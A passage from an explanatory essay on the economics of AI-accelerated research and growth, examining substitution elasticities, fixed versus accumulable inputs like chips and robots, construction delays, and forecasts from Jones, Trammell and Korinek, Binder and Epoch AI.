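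If σ is exactly 1, however, they show that an explosion is possible even when people still do some of the tasks, provided the automated share is large enough. (Philip Trammell found an error in the published proof of this result and supplied a correct one.) So whether σ is slightly below 1 or exactly 1 matters a great deal in the very long run, but the case of σ = 0.9 suggests that the two are hard to tell apart over a few decades.

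Automation may also continue. Suppose AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. A constant number of researchers can then sustain exponential growth, because they crowd onto fewer and fewer tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the ceiling for this setting. With L researchers and a share s of tasks that only people can do, it is

L·s^(−1/(1−σ))

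At σ = 0.5, halving s raises the ceiling fourfold. It doubles once because each remaining task gets twice as many people, and again because half as many tasks limit the total.

Reassignment to other tasks works better for people than for most fixed inputs. A researcher whose data analysis is automated can move to designing trials, but patients with a rare disease can't relieve a shortage of observatory sites. When an input is tied to one kind of task, automating other tasks doesn't free up more of it, so the doubling from reassigning people disappears. Research can still benefit from having fewer other weak links, but only until the tasks that need the fixed input are the only ones left.

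Aghion and colleagues ask what happens if machines do everything, including the thinking, far better than people. Even then, some tasks may be both essential and hard to improve. They take this idea from the economist William Baumol, who noticed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, so slow industries increasingly determine overall growth. Similarly, if a superintelligent system raised productivity to infinity in some share of tasks, output would depend entirely on the others. If those could not be radically improved, output would stay finite and might not grow much more.

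To illustrate this, they compare computers, which have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, with power stations, whose efficiency has improved modestly and cannot exceed Carnot's limit. Economic growth did not speed up as computers did. They suggest that natural laws, more than the limits of thinking, may be the final constraint on growth.

The argument depends on some tasks being both essential and impossible to improve, and Aghion and colleagues do not estimate how many are. In their argument, output can still keep growing if machines can do these tasks cheaply, even without getting better at them, because people can build more machines and output can rise in proportion to their number. Such a task therefore limits growth permanently only if its productivity cannot rise and nobody can add more of whatever performs it.

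Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving at the historical rate, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The tasks still done by people would have limited the gains from better tractors and computers. The exact figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti relied on an AI research tool, ChatGPT's Deep Research, to determine which tasks were automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

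They also simulate the future with σ = 0.3, with automation and research speeding each other up. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. In a companion essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones concludes that large gains will come only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. The simulations assume that machines will eventually do every task. A task that needed something no machine could supply would presumably delay the explosion further or prevent it.

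### When the budget is fixed but the inputs are not

Benjamin Jones uses the same task-based approach for the narrower question of how much faster a laboratory or field could make progress with the money it already has. His answer depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive AI is at those tasks (averaged with extra weight on the ones it does worst), and the strength of bottlenecks, which σ determines.

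In Jones's main example, σ is 0.5 and a third of the research budget goes to inputs other than labour. If every task that machines now do became infinitely productive, progress would speed up 2.25 times. Those tasks include the work of microscopes and particle accelerators, so Jones also considers AI that does only half of the non-labour tasks. Infinite productivity in that half would speed up progress 1.44 times. If AI instead took over 90% of the tasks that people now do, and all machines were infinitely productive, progress could be up to 225 times faster. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In this example, AI can't speed up progress tenfold, however intelligent it is, until it has taken over about half of people's research tasks.

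Jones takes the smaller numbers seriously. He notes that raising growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, a factor of 1.44, would make living standards about 50 times higher after 150 years, compared with about 15 times higher at 1.8%. But this assumes the faster growth lasts. Jones accepts evidence that ideas get harder to find, both in the economy as a whole and in computer chips, and he says a burst of AI progress would then have a larger effect at first than in the long run. To hold growth at 2.6%, research effort would have to keep growing 44% faster than before, so a single 1.44-fold jump would not be enough.

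An even more important assumption here is that people do the tasks AI does not do, as productively as they do now, and that the laboratory can hire as many people as it can afford at the going wage. When AI makes some tasks almost free, the laboratory spends the savings on the remaining ones. With the number of people fixed, the ceiling formula gives 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 in the 2.25 arises because people used to receive two thirds of the budget and now receive all of it, so the laboratory employs half as many again.

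The next table applies the same split to each of Jones's cases. The last column assumes that every remaining task keeps exactly the people, equipment and materials it has today.

| What AI and other machines do with infinite productivity | Share of today's budget spent on the remaining tasks | Speed-up in Jones's model | Speed-up if the remaining inputs cannot grow or move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
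| All the non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Those, plus a quarter of people's tasks | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| Those, plus 90% of people's tasks | 1/15 | 225 | 15 |

At σ = 0.5, each figure in the last column is the square root of the figure beside it, so the gap between the two columns widens as AI does more. In the bottom row, making the other tasks free speeds up research 15 times. Moving all the researchers onto the remaining tenth of their tasks gives each of those tasks ten times as many people, and spending the whole budget on them adds half as many again, which brings the total speedup to 225 times. If researchers and money couldn't be moved this way, AI would have to take over 85% of people's tasks, instead of about half, to speed up research tenfold.

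Jones takes wages and prices as given because research and development is only about 3% of the economy. This is reasonable for the work that people do, and a single laboratory can hire at the market rate. It is less reasonable when every laboratory in a field wants more of the same thing at once. If companies all needed volunteers with the same rare disease, they would bid against each other, and most of the extra money would go into higher payments.

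In Jones's model, progress is proportional to the research budget, however strong the bottlenecks are and however good AI becomes, because a laboratory with twice the money can buy twice as much of everything. But a field that already enrols every patient with its disease cannot run more trials, even if its budget doubles.

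## When the scarce input can be built from output

Doubling the budget helps a field that is short of microscopes or robots, because part of the money pays to build more. The ceiling on research effort is proportional to the complementary input, X, so it rises as X grows. Poor substitution for X then limits how fast research effort can grow without capping it.

### Thinkers and machines in pairs

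The most extreme case is one with no substitution (σ = 0). Suppose thinkers and machines work only in pairs, one unit of cognitive labour, C, with one unit of X, so a surplus of either produces nothing. Each pair makes goods worth 0.6 a year. People consume half of the goods and spend the other half on new units of C and X. Each unit costs 1, and 5% of all units wear out every year. A constant share of the pairs does research, so research effort grows as fast as the number of pairs.

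A pair leaves 0.3 a year for reinvestment and a new pair costs 2, so the number of pairs grows by 15% a year before wear and 10% after it. If AI makes thinking free, output doesn't change that day, because every machine already had its thinker. But a new pair then costs only 1, the price of its machine, so the same 0.3 buys twice as many pairs. Growth rises to 30% a year before wear and 25% after it, and stays there. The number of pairs then doubles about every three years instead of about every seven.

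X still limits output throughout. Output at any moment is exactly 0.6 times the number of machines, and more thinking would not increase it. But output will eventually exceed any level. If no one could build more machines, free thinking would never have raised output.

The growth rate in this example is

g = s·y/(p_C + p_X) − d

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, y is a pair's yearly yield, p_C and p_X are the prices of the two units, and d is the share that wears out. Free thinking removes p_C, so its effect depends on how much of a pair's cost was thinking. If thinking had been only a tenth of the cost, growth would have risen from 10% to 11.7%. If it had been two thirds, which is roughly the share of wages in research spending, growth would have risen to 40%. Some substitution also helps. At σ = 0.5 and a = 1/2, unlimited thinking doubles what each machine yields, and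 growth reaches 55%.

People might reinvest less once thinking is free. If they cut the reinvested share from a half to a fifth, growth would be 7%, slower than before AI. Trammell and Korinek study saving in an economy where machines can replace workers and keep improving. Under the usual assumptions about how people weigh consumption now against later, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from speeding up. The exception is an economy where people become less and less willing to shift consumption between years as they get richer.

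### Three ways X can behave

With σ below 1 and thinking abundant, research effort is a constant multiple of X, so the growth of technology depends on how X grows. If X grows at rate g, the extra effort raises the growth rate of technology, while the increasing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it. The two effects balance when technology grows at λg/β.

The table compares a constant X, an X that grows at a rate research doesn't affect, and an X that people build from output. The second case might describe patients, whose number grows with the population. The last column uses λ = β = 1 and σ = 0, with technology growing 2% a year at the start. For the X that people build, that column uses the pairs above and assumes thinking is already free.

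| Supply of X | Research effort | Long-run growth of technology | Growth of technology after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Falls towards zero | 1.7% |
| Grows at an outside rate g | Grows at g | Settles at λg/β | 2.4% if g = 4% |
| People build more of it from output | Grows as fast as reinvestment allows | Settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X, or keeps accelerating if technology also raises output | 13%, or 28% if technology also raises output |

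In the middle row, growth is still climbing towards 4% after ten years. In the bottom row, X grows at 25% a year, and technology will eventually grow at 25% too if it has no effect on output. Substitutability is equally low in all three rows, so a forecaster can't use it alone to choose between them.

### When better technology makes growth accelerate

Now suppose technology raises the yield of each pair, so that a pair makes 0.6·A a year. X then grows at 0.3·A − 0.05, which is 25% when A = 1 and 55% when A = 2. This is the loop behind Aghion and colleagues' Type II explosion. With the numbers in the table, X grows at 31% a year after five years and 68% after ten, and X becomes infinite shortly after year 13.

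This acceleration happens for any finite β, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Even if technology stood still, X would grow at 25% a year, and exponentially growing research effort always produces lasting growth in technology. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion in a more general model. If machines can do all the work of production and research, output approaches infinity by a finite date, whatever the value of β. That is impossible in a real economy, so something the model leaves out, such as construction time, must slow growth first.

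The result changes a lot if AI automates research but workers still have to make the machines and everything else. Output then grows with technology and the number of workers, and the stock of machines grows in proportion to output. With a fixed number of workers, doubling technology, A, doubles the number of research machines. But Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 1/3 for λ/β in the whole economy, and at that value a doubling of A requires eight times as much research effort to keep technology growing at the same rate, so growth fades unless the population grows. If the population does grow, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half.

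Between these two extremes, the result depends on how much of production depends on inputs that people can build. Let α be the share of income that goes to such inputs, and suppose production is Cobb–Douglas:

Y = A·K^α

where K is the stock of machines. Since saving keeps K proportional to output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). When machines also do the research, R grows with K, and the idea equation becomes

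growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

If the exponent is positive, each advance in technology speeds up the next. Rearranging gives a simple condition for acceleration:

1 − α < λ/β

The left side is the share of income that goes to things people can't build. With λ/β at 1/3, growth accelerates only if that share is below a third. Workers alone now receive about two thirds of income, so automating research isn't enough. If machines also did all the work of production, only natural resources would remain, and their share is below 5%. Another estimate that Trammell and Korinek mention puts λ/β at about 3/5, after allowing for the fall in average ability as more people became researchers. AI avoids that fall because a laboratory can copy its best system, but even at 3/5, workers' present share is slightly too high for acceleration.

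The condition may not hold permanently, because the resource share rises as machines accumulate if machines and resources are complements. An economy could therefore accelerate for a long time and slow down only after that share had reached about a third. Trammell and Korinek expect this pattern if λ is smaller than β. Once resources limit production, output grows only as fast as technology raises output per unit of resources.

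Another objection is that faster discovery could weaken firms' incentive to do research. In some growth models, a firm pays for research only because it will profit from a discovery until a rival makes a better one. Faster discovery shortens that period, so firms cut back on research even though they have the machines to do more. Trammell and Korinek note that automating research may then fail to raise growth at all. Governments and charities are presumably less affected, because they pay for a lot of research without expecting a monopoly.

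### Following a laboratory robot back

Under the ingredients test, an input is accumulable only if everything essential to making it is accumulable too, so the test also applies to each of those ingredients.

Suppose every laboratory robot needs a fixed amount of some metal, and the world's mines can supply enough for a million robots a year. Spending more on robot factories can't raise production above that. If 5% of robots wear out each year, the stock stops growing at 20 million, because the million new robots only replace the million that wear out. If factories recover all the metal from old robots, the stock can keep growing, but only by a million a year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

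A limit like this can stay hidden for years. Suppose robot makers now use only 1% of the metal that mines could supply. Their demand would reach the limit in about twenty years if it grew at 25% a year, and in nearly fifty if it grew at 10%. An ingredient that firms can easily buy today may therefore still become scarce in a much larger economy.

The table follows a laboratory robot back through its ingredients. The verdicts are judgements about a period of decades.

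| Ingredient | What it takes to make more | Can investment expand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Motors, gears and frames | Machine tools, metal, electricity, machinists | Yes, if it can expand the ingredients |
| Chips | Chip factories, pure chemicals, electricity, engineers | Yes, on the same condition |
| Electricity | Power stations, cables, sites, fuel or sunlight | Yes, until sites or fuel run short |
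| Metal | Mines, ore, electricity | Yes, though poorer ore takes more energy to refine |
| Skilled workers | Training and able people, or machines that can do the job | Within limits for people, yes for machines |

Some of the ingredients form a circle, since chip factories use robots and robots contain chips. This is harmless, because the world already has a stock of both and each can help to make more of the other. The circle only has to produce units faster than they wear out. Trammell and Korinek write the condition for such self-replicating machines as

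dK/dt = s·A·K − d·K

where A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The stock grows exponentially if s·A is greater than d, even with no new technology.

For machines to self-replicate, they must be able to replace people in making machines, but not necessarily in making consumer goods, as Trammell and Korinek explain. If consumer goods still need workers in a Cobb–Douglas mix, consumption grows at α times the growth rate of machines, where α is the exponent on machines. With α = 1/3 and machines growing at 25% a year, consumption grows at about 8%. Laboratories could therefore multiply quickly while hospitals and schools still depended on human staff.

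The step that needs people matters much more if it is inside the circle. Suppose every thousand new robots require one human engineer, and no machine can do the engineer's job. The number of robots can then grow no faster than the number of engineers, and X moves from the bottom row of the earlier table to the middle one. This is true even if the engineers' pay is a tiny fraction of the cost of a robot at the start.

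Scarcity itself pushes firms to replace such workers. Trammell and Korinek consider a robot that can do everything a worker does but costs far more to build than a worker costs to hire. As machinery accumulates, wages rise, and eventually the robot becomes worth building even though its price hasn't fallen. In their model with α = 1/3, this happens when equipment per worker exceeds half the robot's price, or $500,000 for a million-dollar robot. The argument requires that a machine can do the job at some price, so it doesn't apply to an input that no factory can make, such as a good observatory site.

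A fixed input also limits growth less when other inputs can partly replace it. Trammell and Korinek model land as a Cobb–Douglas input (σ = 1), so its share of income stays constant. Once machines can do all the work, output grows at the growth rate of technology divided by land's share. If technology improves by 1% a year and land's share is 5%, output grows by 20% a year. When machines receive only a third of income, the same improvement in technology raises output by 1.5% a year. At σ = 1, a fixed input slows growth without stopping it. Whether land, energy and matter really behave this way is a separate dispute.

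There is little sign yet that machines can produce more machines without human labor. Trammell and Korinek find that economic growth is not rising, and they find little evidence of such self-replication in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment. This is only weak evidence against a later change, since one step that still needs people is enough to keep the whole process growing slowly.

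### When better chips and better software feed each other

In AI research, thinking and experiments both run on chips. Better software gets more AI thinking out of the same chips, but it may do much less for experiments that have to run at large scale. Better chips, or more of them, increase both. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, gains from better software alone will fade, but more or better chips can ease the shortage of experiments.

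Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several connected sectors. Progress in one sector supplies better tools to the others, which they call a technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output funds more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

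A simplified model shows how feedback loops that are too weak to sustain growth separately can speed it up together. Suppose software research and chip research draw on the same pool of computing power, and that better software and better chips both enlarge the pool. Let λ/β be 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips, so that 1% growth in the pool eventually improves software by 0.6% and chips by 0.5%. Neither improvement alone is enough to sustain the pool's growth, but together they enlarge the pool by 1.1%, so growth speeds up. If the extra output also paid for more chips, the total would be higher.

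Davidson and colleagues run what they describe as a simple simulation, matched to recent trends in AI. In it, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. But six years is short enough that the time it takes to build chip factories could change the result considerably.

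Estimates of λ/β for the separate loops vary. Trammell and Korinek observe that the efficiency of chips doubled about every 18 months while the workforce that designed them grew only a fifth as fast, which implies a λ/β of about 5. For AI software they infer a value above 1. If these estimates were right, either kind of research could sustain accelerating progress by itself. But they are probably too high, because they don't account for what each industry borrowed from others or, in the case of software, for the growth in computing power.

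Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* is more cautious. It gives odds of about 50% that the software loop is enough by itself to sustain acceleration, 65% for the loop through chip technology, and 80% for the loop through chip production. These odds are judgements, but their order makes sense, because making more chips of the same design only requires that AI and robots can make the chips, the factories and the ingredients, not that they have better ideas.

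Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current strength of the feedback by multiplying the elasticities along each loop and adding up the loops. Progress in AI sustains its own acceleration if a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to new improvements arriving more than 1% faster, with human researchers and computing power held constant. They estimate that this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since AI coding agents arrived, and this figure seems to be rising. The calculation leaves out the extra chips that higher output could buy, so it measures the part of the feedback that works without new machines.

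For a while, people can also expand computing power faster than the economy grows by spending a larger share of output on it. Trammell and Korinek report that information-processing equipment takes less than 2% of American output. Spending on it could rise tenfold and still take less than a fifth of today's output. But the share can't rise forever, and once it stops, computing power can keep growing only if output grows or chips get cheaper.

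Inputs other than chips might also limit AI research. Trammell and Korinek suggest that progress may depend on information that people produce in the course of ordinary work, such as records of how they solved a problem. Nobody needs to build this input separately, because it grows with economic activity. But a million extra AI researchers wouldn't produce more of it unless the rest of the economy also grew. If production still needed people, this information would grow only as fast as workers and technology allowed, and acceleration would again require λ to be larger than β.

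### Moving tasks from people to machines

Automation can replace an input to a task that people can't build with one that they can. A firm that threshes grain by hand has to find more workers to thresh more, whereas a firm that uses combine harvesters can order another machine. Jones and Tonetti study how moving tasks from labour to capital has affected American productivity since 1950.

At the moment a firm switches, it gains nothing. It replaces a worker when the machine becomes just as cheap, so the cost of the task is the same on the day before and the day after. The gain comes later, because the machine then improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti write productivity growth as

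growth = b + s_K·(m − h)

where m is the rate at which machines improve at their tasks, h is the rate at which people improve at theirs, and s_K is the share of income that goes to machinery. The term b combines h with productivity gains from other sources. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, they find that b was at most −0.1% a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Machinery received about 35% of income on average, which accounts for essentially all of the 1.2% yearly growth in productivity.

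This is why their estimate of the growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 is as high as 87%. With σ = 0.3, the tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that machinery's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, compared with the 42% it actually reached. Faster improvement in machines would then have added almost nothing to growth. Most of the remaining spending would have gone to workers, whose productivity was hardly rising.

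The 87% falls to 57% with σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% with σ = 0.5, which means productivity would have declined. The figure is even more sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses automated. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that automation was so important. Stopping automation in 1987 would have removed at least 20% of later productivity growth in computers, 50% in retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles.

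These figures reflect improvements in machines more than increases in their number. Jones and Tonetti define productivity growth as the output growth left after subtracting the contribution of extra machinery and labour. The 87% therefore mostly excludes growth from building more harvesters. In the paired economy earlier in this section, all the growth came from building more machines of constant quality, so standard accounting would attribute none of it to productivity.

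A few tasks that machines never do can still determine long-run growth. In an earlier, January 2026 draft of the same paper, Jones and Tonetti consider an economy where people must always do a small share of tasks, such as 5%. As machines make everything else cheap, nearly all income goes to the workers who do those tasks, and growth falls to the rate at which people improve. They compare this with a path on which machines eventually do everything and incomes become infinite. In their simulations, output per person is much the same on both paths for 75 years.

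## How fast laboratories, robots and computing power can be expanded

In the paired economy, every machine starts work as soon as someone pays for it. Real machines take months or years to arrive, and until the first new one does, an accumulable input limits research just as a fixed input would.

The delay still matters after the first delivery, because machines that help to make other machines also start late. Damon Binder, a researcher at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, works through the effect in *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster*, one of a series of posts on fully automated economies. Take an economy that reinvests all its output. Each machine makes r machines' worth of new equipment a year, and each new machine takes τ years to build and install. Ignoring wear, the number of machines grows at the rate g that solves

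g = r·e^(−gτ)

The last factor appears because the machines entering service today are the work of the stock that existed τ years ago, which was smaller. If τ is short compared with the doubling time, g is close to r. If τ is long, growth depends mainly on τ, and a higher r adds little. Solving the equation gives these doubling times:

| Machines' worth of equipment each machine makes per year (r) | No delay | Half-year delay | Two-year delay | Five-year delay |
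|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 1.0 years | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 0.2 years | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |

If equipment could be built instantly, machines that made ten times as much of it would double in number ten times as fast, but with a five-year construction time they would double less than three times as fast. In the case shown in the table's bottom right-hand cell, doubling every machine's output would cut the doubling time from 1.7 years to 1.4, while halving the construction time would cut it to 1.1.

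### The cost of haste

Money can shorten some waits. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, use the term "time compression diseconomies" for what a firm loses by squeezing an investment into less time. They illustrate this with a British lord's lawn. A visitor who wants one like it can easily buy the soil, seed and mowing, but the lord says the upkeep must continue for five centuries.

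Dierickx and Cool explain the loss as ordinary diminishing returns, with time as the fixed input. Business students learn less in one year than in two, even with twice the teaching, and a crash research programme usually achieves less than one that spreads the same money over a longer period. The exponent λ in the idea equation describes the same loss. At λ = 0.5, twice the research effort for half as long yields 71% as much progress.

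The evidence on construction is more mixed. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, studied 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010 and found that haste would have raised costs in only 12% of them. Most of the others would have been cheaper on a faster schedule, and finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million per project on average. Companies often seem to build more slowly than the cheapest speed, so better planning by AI could bring some gains. But we can infer little about the cost of halving a schedule from the saving on a single month.

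Extra money also shortens some delays less than others. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) uses a simulation to show how the cost of investing faster depends on the productivity of the investment process, the length of its cycles, and limits on how much investment a firm can absorb. A laboratory that receives fifty robots in one week, for example, is limited by how fast its one team can install them.

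In the economy of the table, finishing construction a year sooner is worth the extra cost as long as the percentage increase in cost is smaller than one year's growth. With a two-year delay and r = 0.3, builders should pay up to 22% more to save a year. With r = 1 they should pay up to 53% more, and with r = 3 slightly more than double. A fast-growing automated economy would therefore pay for speed that looks wasteful today, so present construction times probably overstate the delays it would accept.

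### What robots speed up at the bench

Laboratory robots are among the easier inputs to expand. A routine water-quality test at the National Institute of Clean-and-Low-Carbon Energy in China involves 34 small physical actions, such as opening caps, pipetting and pressing buttons. A trained operator takes 25 to 30 minutes per test and completes 12 to 15 a day. *Infrastructure First* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm and hand that complete 40 to 45 a day.

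The arm moves at about human speed but can work far longer hours. At 25 to 30 minutes a test, 40 to 45 tests take between 17 and 22 hours, so one station has little room to do more in a day at that pace. A laboratory that wants 500 tests a day needs about a dozen stations. Each test still takes as long as it did before, and a faster arm would not shorten the wait for the instrument to finish calibrating.

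But the stations are cheap to copy. Liu and colleagues put the hardware for one at about $10,000, so a million dollars would buy a hundred, enough for over 4,000 tests a day. Each station also produces about 10 gigabytes of data a day and needs computing power on site, and the partner laboratories in Egypt had little reliable computing power on the laboratory floor. Money can buy this too, but someone has to maintain it.

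The gain is largest where trained people are scarce. Among the countries Liu and colleagues compare, the median rich country has 5,709 researchers per million people and the median Global South country has 420. Training more researchers takes years, whereas a station could be running within months. However, Liu and colleagues are arguing for wider use of such machines, and a routine water test is easier to automate than most research.

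Figures from earlier robotic laboratories measure such different things that the largest number does not identify the most productive laboratory. A mobile robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, in a field where a person rarely manages more than about ten reactions a day. A system for making thin films can produce up to 6,048 films a day. An autonomous materials laboratory made a little over two new target materials a day. The robot scientist Adam could start up to 1,000 biology experiments a day, but that figure does not show how soon each one finished.

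Automated laboratories also need people. At Ginkgo, staff still loaded the machines while the laboratory tested about 200 recipes a day on average. More robots would not have shortened each plate's incubation.

### How fast an automated industry could copy itself

If laboratories can buy robots, the next limit is how fast industry can make them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) But an economy could not double its robots every six weeks for long, because robots need steel, factories and electricity, and the supply of these takes much longer to double.

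Binder uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry uses. From these he calculates the fastest a whole economy could grow if it reinvested everything, using a method devised by John von Neumann. If robots and computers replaced workers and there were no other new technology, output would double about once a year. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips barely changes the result, because they are a small part of what such an economy must build. *The industrial explosion* separately estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology.

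The delays in Binder's model are short because he assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay and speeds construction up to the fastest rate anyone has demonstrated. He keeps limits on some processes, such as the hardening of concrete and the months or years it takes to reduce defects at a new chip plant. A silicon wafer now takes roughly 90 days to pass through an advanced chip plant, and he assumes AI can cut this to a third. With these delays, and with factories running around the clock, the doubling time rises from about ten and a half months to about a year.

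Binder leaves out waiting lists. A power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers now wait years for one because manufacturers have so many orders. Ignoring these waits is reasonable for an economy that has already built enough transformer factories, but less so for the first few years, when everyone would want transformers at once.

Binder studies the first years after full automation in *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at its maximum rate. If people keep consuming as much as they do now, energy production can't double within the first two years, however much of the remaining output they reinvest. With half of output reinvested and a half-year construction delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for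 reuse would save a few months at most, because most are in use and much of the rest is housing. An input that depends on heavy industry therefore expands slowly for at least two years, even on assumptions that lead to explosive growth later.

One objection is that machines may never do some tasks. Binder replies that if people had to keep doing one task in twenty, production could still grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because workers could move to it from the other tasks. This works only for tasks that need nothing but people. Binder also expects regulation to slow the process without stopping it, because any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

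An engineer at a Samsung chip plant argues in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that even AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip production only from 14% a year to between 17% and 18% over the next two to three years. The engineer calls this a personal guess but gives concrete reasons. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Buyers wait 12 to 18 months for a machine, and assembly alone takes four or five months. A change at one production step can cause defects hundreds of steps later, so engineers have to run real wafers, each of which can take months, to find the cause. In the most advanced plants, this learning has historically taken one to two years.

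The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little, because advanced plants are already automated except for maintenance and repair. A shortage of technicians is easier to fix, since entry-level training takes only eight to ten weeks. The engineer would reconsider if, for example, ASML tripled its output within two years or simulations became accurate enough to replace test wafers.

The engineer's forecast and Binder's differ partly because they cover different periods. Growth of 18% a year for the next three years is compatible with yearly doublings ten years later, after the economy has built far more factories for chip-making equipment. They mainly disagree about how much AI can shorten the learning period in a new plant. Binder assumes AI can cut such delays to about a third, while the engineer doubts that anything except processing more wafers will shorten them. For the first few years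 the slower forecast seems safer, because the engineer has direct experience of the problem and there is not yet any example of AI shortening the learning period that much.

### How long computing power takes to arrive

Computing power has nevertheless grown much faster than 14% a year. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading AI supercomputers increased about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. Their hardware cost increased 1.9-fold a year, and their power needs doubled each year. In March 2025 the largest, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware and used about 300 megawatts. If the trends continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, and power would be the hardest of these to supply.

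The largest computers can grow quickly even when chip plants expand slowly, because chips improve and buyers spend more on each machine. Makers of AI chips can also take production capacity from other products, but once AI uses most of the advanced capacity, making more chips requires more plants.

The wait therefore depends on how much computing power a buyer wants. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives these estimates, based on figures from mid-2025:

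| Spending on computing power | What it requires | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power station | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Major upgrades to existing chip plants | About 2 years |
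| About $300 billion | New advanced chip plants | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to construction time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that pace a company would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer construction would delay this until about 2035. The forecast also assumes that investors expand in tenfold steps and wait to see whether each step pays off before funding the next, so longer construction also delays that information. Even on the slower path, computing power would grow more than sixtyfold in a decade, an average of about 1.5 times a year.

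The main counterexample is Colossus, a data centre that xAI finished in 122 days. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years. Colossus shows how quickly a determined company can house existing chips, not how quickly more chips can be produced. Epoch AI accepts that waits may lengthen only half as much as it expects, and that companies could apply for permits before they have the money or spend heavily to save time. It doubts that these measures would prevent a slowdown.

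### Fixed for months, accumulable over years

Whether computing power is fixed or accumulable thus depends on how long an AI-driven acceleration lasts. The next table assumes that AI has multiplied cognitive labour by 1,000, that σ = 0.5 with equal weights, and that computing power for research keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Today's amounts are set to 1. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimates to show what someone could order at the start and receive in time.

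| Time since thinking became abundant | Computing power | Research effort | New supply that could arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2.5 | Rented chips |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 5 | Bought chips |
| 3 years | 16 | 31 | Data centres and output from upgraded chip plants |
| 5 years | 98 | 178 | Output from new chip plants |

If computing power didn't grow, research effort would stay just under twice today's level. With the growth in computing power, it is only a quarter higher after three months, and that gain comes from chips that companies ordered before AI made thinking abundant. An AI company can rent more chips, but only ones that someone else stops using, so the world's supply doesn't change. Computing power is therefore close to fixed in an intelligence explosion that lasts months. If software progress needs more than about three times today's research effort to keep accelerating,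 it slows down before new hardware can help.

Over five years, the same inputs and the same σ give 178 times today's effort. Computing power still limits research in every row, but now it determines how fast research proceeds. Shortening the wait for chip plants speeds up AI research almost in proportion, while more thinking adds little.

The case for a halt within months depends on thinking being a poor substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reach opposite conclusions on this depending on whether they count all research computing power or only experiments near the scale of the largest models. Forethought thinks σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is most likely between 0.83 and 1 in AI research, which would put the ceiling at 32 times today's effort or higher even with no new chips. It gives a 10–40%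 chance that software improvements alone could raise the effective computing power for training at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

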